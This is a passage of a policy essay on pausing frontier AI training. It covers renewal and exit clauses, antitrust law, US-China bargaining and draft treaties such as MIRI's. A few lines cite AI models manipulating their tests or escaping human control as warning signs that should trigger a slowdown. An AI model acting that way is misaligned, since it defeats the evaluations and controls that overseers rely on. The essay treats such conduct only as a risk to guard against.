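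*Renewal* means the parties negotiate during the last weeks of the pause. Companies that want to resume training can lobby their governments then, as Finke also points out, and a party that needs the pause less can ask for concessions. If the pause ends unless everyone agrees to extend it, any party can demand concessions in return for agreeing. If it continues unless someone objects, as in the Prussian and Danish armistice of 1848, it doesn't lapse just because negotiations are slow. Either way, a developer that isn't sure of renewal will probably prepare to restart.

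If parties can leave the pause by giving notice, a party that intends to leave has a reason to prepare quietly and announce late. The notice period should therefore be long enough for the others to restart their own training, but not much longer, because a known end date makes cheating more tempting. Inspections should probably become more frequent once anyone gives notice.

*Automatic resumption after a breach* removes the fixed end date and should make cheating less attractive, because the other parties would resume training. But it gives a party that wants to leave a reason to find a breach or provoke one. A single false alarm could also end a pause that everyone was keeping. A short delay before resumption, while the parties examine the evidence, would reduce that danger but give a real cheat a few more days.

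The threat also has to be believable. In Gan's model, a government restarts after a breach only if the position it recovers is worth the extra cost and danger of racing. Under the scenario's risk figures, which give an immediate race an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. People who are very worried about AI may therefore find it hard to deter cheating by threatening to resume.

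The parties could also end the pause in steps by attaching a *relaxation condition* to each increase in the limit. Developers would then spend the last weeks trying to meet the condition. This is useful if the condition requires better safety, but much less useful if developers can meet it by doing well on a predictable test. Finke expects some companies to pursue the condition whatever its purpose, and others to work to keep the limits in place even when development has become safe.

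For a first trial of a few weeks, a fixed term seems best, with a modest limit on the size of the first training runs afterwards. The overhang is small, an undetected cheat can't get far ahead before the pause expires, and the parties don't have to agree in advance on what counts as a breach. For a pause of a year or more, those advantages mostly disappear, and it looks better to let the pause continue by default, with each party free to leave by giving notice.

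### What a failed trial costs

The argument for testing assumed that a failed trial costs little. For a short pause between countries, this is mostly right.

In the simple version of Gan's model, if a *leader* stops for six weeks while its follower secretly continues, the follower closes about a fifth of the capability gap and still needs more than ten months to catch up. The leader can recover from that loss, but a year of undetected cheating would erase its whole lead. Even a year in which both sides comply would leave the leader somewhat less secure, because the follower could then catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12.

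A leader could lose more from the terms of an agreement than from the time spent paused. Plan A would make new methods public and let China's share of the world's compute grow, so China would be much better placed if the agreement failed. A trial that only stopped training would not include those terms.

A *follower* loses little in six weeks if it was going to stay behind anyway. But it risks the leader cheating and getting too far ahead to catch, which becomes more likely as AI does more of the research. If a lead worth a year of full-speed progress is decisive, Gan's figures imply that a leader would need 12 months to gain it by cheating from the start of the pause, 7 months if it began a year in, and under 4 if it began two years in. The follower may also gain chips more slowly than the leader, for example because of export controls. If the follower's compute doubled during a one-year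 pause while the leader's tripled, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's would be 50% higher when training resumed.

Companies that are only weeks apart have more to lose from a short pause than countries that are months apart. A company that cheats for six weeks could easily become the leader, and a rival that kept to the pause may never regain its place.

The jump after a long pause also endangers people outside the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a pause that is too early or badly run can leave the world worse off than before, with less political will and more unused compute. It still estimates a 50% chance of a great future after a crude ten-year slowdown, compared with 20% without a slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but that person takes the overhang seriously and would still accept the risk.

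## Who can commit whom

A general can order the army to stop firing but can't make peace for the country. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister may sign a treaty for a state, and almost anyone else needs written authority. Under Article 8, an unauthorised signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

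People without authority sometimes stop fighting too. At Christmas 1914, soldiers on parts of the Western Front stopped shooting and met between the trenches, and their generals forbade them to do it again. Most of the AI company employees who called for pacing in July 2026 were in a similar position, since they couldn't stop their employers' training runs.

In AI, a company's chief executive is the closest equivalent to a military commander, and can stop that company's training runs but not a rival's. Chief executives who agree to stop together may be breaking competition law. A government can order all the companies in its jurisdiction to stop, but the leading developers are in both the United States and China, so no single government can stop them all.

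### Why companies may not be allowed to pause together

The legal scholar Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the problem under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A court would have up to three questions to answer about a pause:

1. *Did the companies agree to it?* A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement with a rival, so Section 1 doesn't apply.
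2. *Is the agreement illegal per se?* Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing products.
3. *If not, do its benefits to competition outweigh its harms?* Lawyers call this test the rule of reason. A pause might fail it even if it made everyone safer, because safety may not count as a benefit to competition.

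The third question is difficult because of a Supreme Court case from 1978. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous work. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the danger was catastrophic and fell mostly on people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

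The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work on it and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

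Advance promises, notifications, inspections and penalties would make a pause reliable, but they would also be the best evidence a plaintiff could have that the companies had made an agreement.

### Amodei, Altman and the waiver

In September, Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate talks between the companies, or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

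Altman and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Companies can admit outside evaluators or share safety research without limiting what they produce, and the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks they have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Altman is probably right that such work can start now, though Amodei is probably also right that companies need the government's help to agree on how fast to develop AI. A waiver that covered only conversations might not be enough for such an agreement, because the companies would still be exposed to antitrust claims once they acted on it.

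The government could help in three ways, which differ a good deal in how much they protect:

- *Guidance.* The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. The department could also answer a specific proposal with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to sue. Neither would stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.
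- *An exemption.* Congress could protect a defined kind of agreement from private lawsuits as well.
- *An order.* Congress could require developers to stop at a stated threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. It would also bind American companies that had refused to join a voluntary pause.

An antitrust exemption has little support. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about one for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed it but welcomed guidance. One pointed out that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the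 Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning that big companies want protection from smaller ones.

An American waiver would not apply in Europe, where companies mostly have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, though this doesn't bind national courts. The statement in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) that there is nobody to ask in Europe is therefore slightly too strong.

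### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want triple damages, an injunction and the right to represent other subscribers nationwide.

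Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as a sign that Amodei knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait as a sign of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

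Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They think the law forbids the companies' "shortcut" of agreeing to hold back together.

The case may well fail. The chief executives agreed in public that development should be slower, but they named no limit or date. Courts generally require more than evidence that rivals said or did similar things. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that any product got worse.

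Even a weak antitrust case makes an informal pause between companies harder, though. In 1958 the nuclear powers could each stop testing and say they would hold off only as long as the others did. If a chief executive makes the same offer today, a plaintiff can use it as evidence. A company can safely announce a pause that it will keep regardless of its rivals, but such a pause doesn't test whether rivals can rely on one another. A trial of mutual restraint between American companies therefore probably needs government backing, even if every company wants to take part.

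The US government can restrict AI companies. In 2026 it used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Those measures covered releases, and limiting training might require a new law. But the main obstacle at present is that the White House doesn't want one. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

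### A pause freezes a lead

On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, gave a different reason for refusing. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that, on an optimistic reading, this position could change if China cooperated.

China has its own reason to refuse, because if both countries stop, the leader keeps its lead. The follower will want something in return for giving up its chance to catch up, while the leader worries that anything it gives will help the follower overtake it.

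A simple model shows how much room there is for a deal. Suppose that being ahead in AI is worth $V$ to either country. The follower has a probability $p$ of ending up ahead if nobody pauses and a lower probability $q$ if both do. A pause therefore costs the follower $(p-q)V$ and gives the leader the same amount. Each country also gains from a lower risk of catastrophe, the follower by $s_F$ and the leader by $s_L$. A payment of $K$ from the leader to the follower leaves neither worse off if

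$$(p-q)V - s_F \;\le\; K \;\le\; (p-q)V + s_L$$

If $V$ is 100, $p$ is 0.3, $q$ is 0.1 and each country values the added safety at 5, any payment between 15 and 25 leaves both better off. If the follower thinks the danger is exaggerated, $s_F$ falls to zero and the range narrows to 20 to 25. If neither believes in the danger, the pause only moves value from one country to the other, and neither gains from a deal.

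So a deal is possible in principle as long as at least one side takes the danger seriously. It is harder to decide what one side should give the other in return for pausing. China's greatest shortage is of advanced chips, but the United States could not take them back if the pause collapsed. Tariff cuts or access to frozen assets would be easier to stop, and the six powers paid Iran in instalments for the same reason.

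In a six-week pause, $p-q$ is close to zero, so the follower should need very little compensation unless it expects a later treaty to copy the pause's terms.

The United States and China may not agree on who needs the deal more. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each government thinks the other is the one asking for help, both will expect concessions.

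### Pressure, or a pact without trust

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" Chinese AI to get a deal that limits both countries. The obvious way to do that is to restrict China's access to chips.

A threat of this kind works only if the United States would not carry it out once China agreed. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). There is no public sign that Washington had offered to hold off in exchange for limits on training. It could still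 offer to relax the rules, but China might doubt that the change would last.

The pressure may also weaken with time. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because they were trying to develop their own, though he thinks they are probably many years behind. According to Asia Times, the Chinese consensus is that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Both could be right, and the threat would then be stronger in 2027 than in 2032.

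In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two governments need to agree only on which catastrophes to prevent, without bargaining over speed. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing much more of the research by itself or stronger attempts by models to manipulate their tests. When the signs appeared, specified development steps would slow down or stop. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

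This is a good way to get agreement from governments that share few values, but it doesn't solve the problem that one party is ahead. The warning signs will probably appear first in the leader's models. If only the leader has to pause, it will fear being overtaken, and if both have to pause, the follower is again stuck in second place. The parties would also need to look inside each other's companies to see the signs.

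Anton Leicht and Singer are more doubtful about the near future in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Leicht says the industry first has to agree on what pacing means and how to check it, and the government then has to support it, which Trump isn't interested in doing. Leicht also says that if even one major developer refuses, the world faces almost as much risk as before. That seems right for a long slowdown, but a six-week trial could still work without one developer, especially if its purpose was to test the inspectors.

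The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is a little more hopeful, since its full title adds "Don't count them out either."

### How the pause looks from China

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, attributes the dismissal partly to opposition to American containment and thinks China's stance may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

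Chinese academics had already criticised Anthropic's earlier proposal. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic published it three days after filing confidentially for an initial public offering. The Fudan analysts suspect that a call for safety also works as advertising, because the figures that show the danger also show investors how good the models are. They cite concerns that a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market. They also doubt that anyone could verify a pause, and expect the technology to advance several generations while diplomats negotiate.

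The timing is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't answer the argument for a pause, which would have stopped Anthropic's own training too. The point about slow diplomacy is stronger, and it is a reason to try a short pause first.

Other Chinese sources are more open to cooperation. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. In a speech that summer, Xi said AI must always remain under human control. China Central Television then published two conditions for talks, and many readers took them to be the government's. The United States would have to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and show that any rules applied equally to its own companies.

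The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is mostly met already, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require outside audits of frontier models from 2028. This is somewhat optimistic, since Beijing may not accept audits required by an American state as proof. The think tank's account of China's motives is more convincing. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an uncontrollable model built by an American company in a hurry could threaten that. China would have a selfish reason to slow the United States down even if it trusted its own companies.

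### What came of the talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then went to Washington and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

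Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

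On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. In Shenzhen the following week, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not limit AI training. After the meeting, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

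None of this amounts to a ceasefire, but it has some value. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, less than two months before they signed the partial test ban. The hotline didn't produce the treaty, but a pause in AI training would need a similar channel for complaints and false alarms.

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to pursue it while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to start because the United States and China both belong to it, but its declarations aren't legally binding and the proposal doesn't include a pause. The compact's rules on disclosing incidents could still be useful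 to inspectors later.

### Those left out

A treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't joined it. France's nuclear tests didn't end the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, probably in part because France was so far behind the three states observing it. In an AI pause, an outsider close to the frontier would be much harder to ignore.

Armed groups outside a ceasefire cause a similar problem. In February 2016 the United States and Russia arranged a cessation of hostilities in Syria that excluded the Islamic State and the Nusra Front. Nusra's fighters were mixed in with rebel groups that had accepted the terms, so Russia and the Syrian government could keep bombing those areas and say they were attacking Nusra. During an AI pause, a company could rent its chips to a startup that the agreement didn't cover. The rules should therefore apply to large clusters, whoever is using them.

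An armed group may attack to wreck a ceasefire, but an AI developer outside a pause has no reason to provoke anybody, because it gains on its rivals for as long as they stay paused. The parties can still slow it down by controlling supplies. Advanced chips come from a few companies in a few places, so a state outside the pause would struggle to build a frontier cluster if the chipmaking countries refused to sell to it.

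Many more developers build on downloadable models. The Fudan analysts count thousands of startups, university laboratories and open-source groups, and conclude that no pause could cover them all. They are right, but a short pause doesn't need to cover them all. A small group can improve a downloaded model with modest hardware, but it can't pretrain a frontier model that way. The best open-weight models are probably far enough behind the frontier that they won't catch up during a six-week pause, though a year-long pause could let developers outside it take the lead.

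The outsiders' starting point also depends on what the larger companies publish, so a longer pause would probably have to stop the release of weights close to the frontier. This would disrupt China's AI strategy, which has open models as a centrepiece. The United States hasn't asked its own market to give up such models either. Its unpublished framework for frontier models exempts Chinese open-weight models, which therefore face fewer restrictions there than American models do.

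### What few parties could try

| Who takes part | What they could try | What it would leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| One company | A pause announced in advance and checked by outsiders | Whether rivals would do the same |
| Two or more companies | Joint tests of monitoring, with training continuing | Whether anyone would stop |
| One government and its companies | A short pause ordered by law | Whether a foreign rival would keep one |
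| The United States and China | A short pause in the largest training runs | Whether it could last for years |

A single company could begin a trial pause tomorrow with no legal difficulty. It could announce the dates, let inspectors in and find out whether they could confirm that training had stopped. Several companies could let the same inspectors practise on their data centres while training continued. That would carry much less antitrust risk than a joint pause because nobody would be limiting output, although the companies' lawyers might still want a letter from the Justice Department first.

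A pause between rivals needs at least one government, and a pause across the whole frontier needs two. That is few by the standards of arms control, where the test ban treaty still needs nine ratifications. The United States and China could pause nearly all of today's frontier training for six weeks without the agreement of any other government.

The two governments could not run a ten-year cap by themselves. Once smaller clusters in other countries began to matter, they would need the cooperation of the chipmaking countries and the states that host big data centres. Limits on publishing weights would also require the cooperation of every country with a capable developer, because a single release anywhere would make a model available to everyone.

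## Proposed sequences from pause to treaty for AI

Hardly any published plans for a binding AI agreement begin with a short joint pause by rivals. Most begin with exchanges of information, bans on a few dangerous uses, or rules for one country's own companies. The plans also lead to different final agreements, and the earlier stages have more to test if the final agreement is very demanding.

### Halting training, or licensing it

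*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed draft. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until they could do so safely. The draft would limit training to well below today's frontier.

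Under the proposed agreement, developers could not train a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and would need approval and monitoring for training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Companies could keep serving their existing models. Researchers would have to stop work that led towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify.

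Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations and five years to perform $10^{24}$. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could exceed the lower limit but could hardly exceed the upper one. But if training methods became six times as efficient each year, then after one year the same chips would need only ten months to match what $10^{24}$ operations achieve today, and after two years only seven weeks. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, although they say this is normally a bad idea.

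*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train above a compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Pauses would enforce the treaty and could happen many times, whereas a ceasefire model has a single pause at the start.

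The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. The audits are a bigger difficulty, since evaluations can't yet certify a model as safe, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. Weak tests will lead to very few pauses if the institutes have to prove that a model is dangerous before they can stop it, but could stop nearly everything if developers have to prove that it is safe, as some of the reviewed proposals require.

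### What comes first

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path to their agreement. They call the path a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and start tracking chips and developing verification methods.
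2. Senior officials get a secure channel. The two countries confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems to each other once a year and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on alignment and the other problems that they need to solve before superintelligence.
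6. They put the solutions into practice and build it.

Nobody has to stop training until the fourth stage, when all the limits take effect together. The third stage tests the inspectors, which is sensible. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban did much the same for twenty years. But this stage wouldn't show whether either country would hold back on training while its rival might be cheating.

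Presidents Trump and Xi have arguably begun the first two stages. Their agreement on human involvement in military decisions resembles a first-stage promise, and their channel for reporting AI incidents belongs in the second stage. Notice of training runs would be more useful for a later pause, but they have not agreed to give it.

According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the easiest agreement for world leaders would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require developers to test models for biological and cyber risks before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to Cold War caps on missiles that limited the possible destruction while leaving each country its deterrent.

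The comparison with arms control is a little optimistic, because satellites could count missile silos but nobody outside a company can see how much its models are speeding up its research. Amodei's plan would embed evaluators who could check this in companies before any international deal.

The AI Futures Project has proposed two sequences. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under a deal called Plan A, which comes before serious domestic regulation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

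A month later the AI Futures Project wrote that it might be better to start with domestic rules in the United States. These would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. This partly answers Treasury Secretary Bessent's objection that the United States can't pause because China won't. The strength of this answer depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which outsiders can only guess.

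The group suggests four rules for American companies, roughly in order of difficulty:

- The government orders a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to run models and none to train them.
- Companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for private work on better models.
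- Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The group would choose either this rule or the previous one.
- Outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is creating, and the government sets a maximum.

As an example of the last rule, the AI Futures Project mentions a limit of 1% per month on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A company that stayed at that limit would have an 11% chance of causing such a disaster within a year and a 45% chance within five years. The real limit would presumably be much lower.

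*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a sequence in which a single company pauses first. The company would stop its research on better models, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if its pause didn't persuade others to follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams and adapt the definition as others joined. Such a pause could start much sooner than an agreement that two governments have to negotiate.

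None of these first steps would delay dangerous capabilities much if it covers only pretraining. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

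A short pause on large pretraining runs would be the easiest for inspectors to check, but it would hardly slow AI down, so it is worth trying mainly for what the parties would learn. The waiting period would slow AI more, but it is very hard to check.

### What moves a plan forward

Scher and colleagues don't specify what has to happen before the coalition moves from one stage to the next, or what it should do if the chip checks fail in the third stage. That is understandable in a hypothetical scenario, but without conditions for moving on, two governments could exchange annual disclosures for ten years and claim progress each time without reaching the next stage.

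Amodei ranks his agreements by difficulty and adds that his broader three-step plan need not go strictly in order. The parties would learn very little about the last agreement from the first, because both governments probably oppose AI-made biological weapons anyway.

The domestic plan has a clearer trigger. The AI Futures Project sees its first pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready, and thinks the US government could order such a pause with almost no preparation. Companies would have a strong reason to help write those rules, but officials who preferred a permanent pause would have a reason to delay them, so a deadline would still be useful.

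A conditional pause by one company depends on its rivals' behaviour. Irving points out that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how others were responding, which companies seldom do. Events in the summer of 2026 support this, since reporters couldn't tell that both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused.

In Finke's plan, an agreement to limit training compute lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties accept the conditions, the limit rises as developers meet them. If the parties can't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

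This sequence is partly modeled on the ozone agreements. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to cooperate on research but not to cut emissions. They negotiated the cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would instead impose limits immediately and postpone only the rules for lifting them, because AI moves too fast to spend several years on research before setting limits.

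### How to leave

Finke also surveyed the exit clauses of earlier treaties. Six of them show how much the terms vary.

| Treaty | Term | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then open-ended | Two years | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
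| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | It ran its full term |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

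The surveyed treaties include rules for a country that wants to leave early, but none specifies an achievement that would solve the problem and end the treaty.

For AI, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider that has been well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins building a data centre. Developers plan to build the largest new data centres in 12 months at best, but the fastest one so far took about four months. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had a notice period shorter than four months.

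Four months is enough only if the members notice the construction immediately. If they take two months to notice, the outsider could have its data centre running two months before they are allowed to resume training. Finke adds that if no outsider is this capable, it would be better to have no withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice of withdrawal, for almost the opposite reason. Their agreement has no end date, and a country may leave only if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During the year of notice, it would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad to approved custody or make them permanently inoperable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could still use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

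That makes the MIRI agreement revocable but hardly reversible, like the German armistice of 1918. A government that wanted to race again would have little reason to withdraw officially, because it could break the agreement without warning, face much the same penalties, and keep its chips for as long as it could defend them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept them, and nobody seems able to make either country comply.

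Plan A is meant to last until 2040. In the scenario, governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035 and then pause until they are ready for superintelligence, so the full pause comes near the end. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches controlled by the rival as one way to destroy the new computing power if the deal breaks down.

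### Does an agreement need a defined exit?

Some supporters of Plan A think the MIRI draft's main weakness is that it has no good plan for ending the halt. They argue that safety researchers would make slower progress without access to more capable models, and that a halt lasting decades would probably collapse. They have run war games of such agreements, and the agreements often broke down.

Defenders of the draft reply that its governing body can change the limits once researchers have a convincing case for safety, and that detailed conditions written now would be mostly guesswork because people will know much more by then. Finke's survey gives them some support, since durable treaties have worked without such conditions.

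The criticism is also slightly unfair to the draft, because Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the limits, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems and a consensus that its methods work. But the Executive Council changes the agreement by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could keep the limits in place indefinitely, even if experts agreed that training had become safe. A country that was ahead when the halt began might be tempted to do that.

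Written conditions would make such a veto harder to justify, though they couldn't prevent it. A fixed term doesn't quite solve the problem either, because under Finke's plan a country that wants to race again can reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. Negotiators have to choose whether a single country can prolong the agreement or end it.

A lack of exit conditions therefore seems a real flaw in a draft, but probably not a reason to reject it. The parties could agree now on who will propose the conditions and by when, and let the existing limits continue if they can't agree on the conditions themselves.

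### The case for going straight to a halt

Moving from pause to treaty in stages takes time, and a dangerous model might arrive before the stages are complete. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström argues that slowing to 50 isn't enough if you don't know where the edge is, so you have to stop the car. Häggström thinks the 14-day waiting period is closer to slowing to 85.

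Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, they argue, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments must also control how people run the model, which requires much more intrusive inspections. In the meantime, chips keep spreading, and governments may start building secret facilities.

A simple calculation shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose that a dangerous model has an even chance of arriving within $h$ years, and that the chance is the same every month until it does. If the stages take $S$ years, the chance that it arrives before they are finished is

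$$P = 1-2^{-S/h}$$

If $h$ is two years, the risk is 16% for stages lasting six months and 41% for stages lasting 18 months. Nobody knows $h$, but people who think it is short have good reason to dislike long preparations.

This counts against stages only if they delay the binding agreement. Negotiators would need time to write a treaty anyway, and the stages can run while they do, as Iran's freeze did during 20 months of talks. Scher and colleagues say there is currently no political will for their agreement, and partly for that reason they describe a staged path to it.

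Lifland's plan to stop first and then negotiate either Plan A or something like the MIRI draft is better timed than most. But it requires the largest concession first, before any inspectors are in place, and the current administration has refused much smaller ones.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the opposite objection, that halting AI progress and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. This is a serious argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against a one-month pause by both, because neither could lose much ground in that time.

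### An illustrative sequence

The sequence below is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. It assumes that the American and Chinese governments take part, order their companies to comply and begin treaty talks on the first day. The numbers are examples of what negotiators would have to settle.

| | 30-day pause | Renewable armistice | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pretraining jobs on more than 10,000 H100 equivalents | Further training of any model that has used $10^{25}$ FLOP, outside approved environments | The same limit, plus rules on research and on publishing weights |
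| Trigger | Both sides list their large clusters and admit inspectors | Inspectors pass the test in the pause | Two successful terms, then ratification |
| Term and notice | Ends on day 30, with no early exit | Six months, continuing unless a party gives 60 days' notice | No end date; 12 months' notice, or four if an outsider is catching up |
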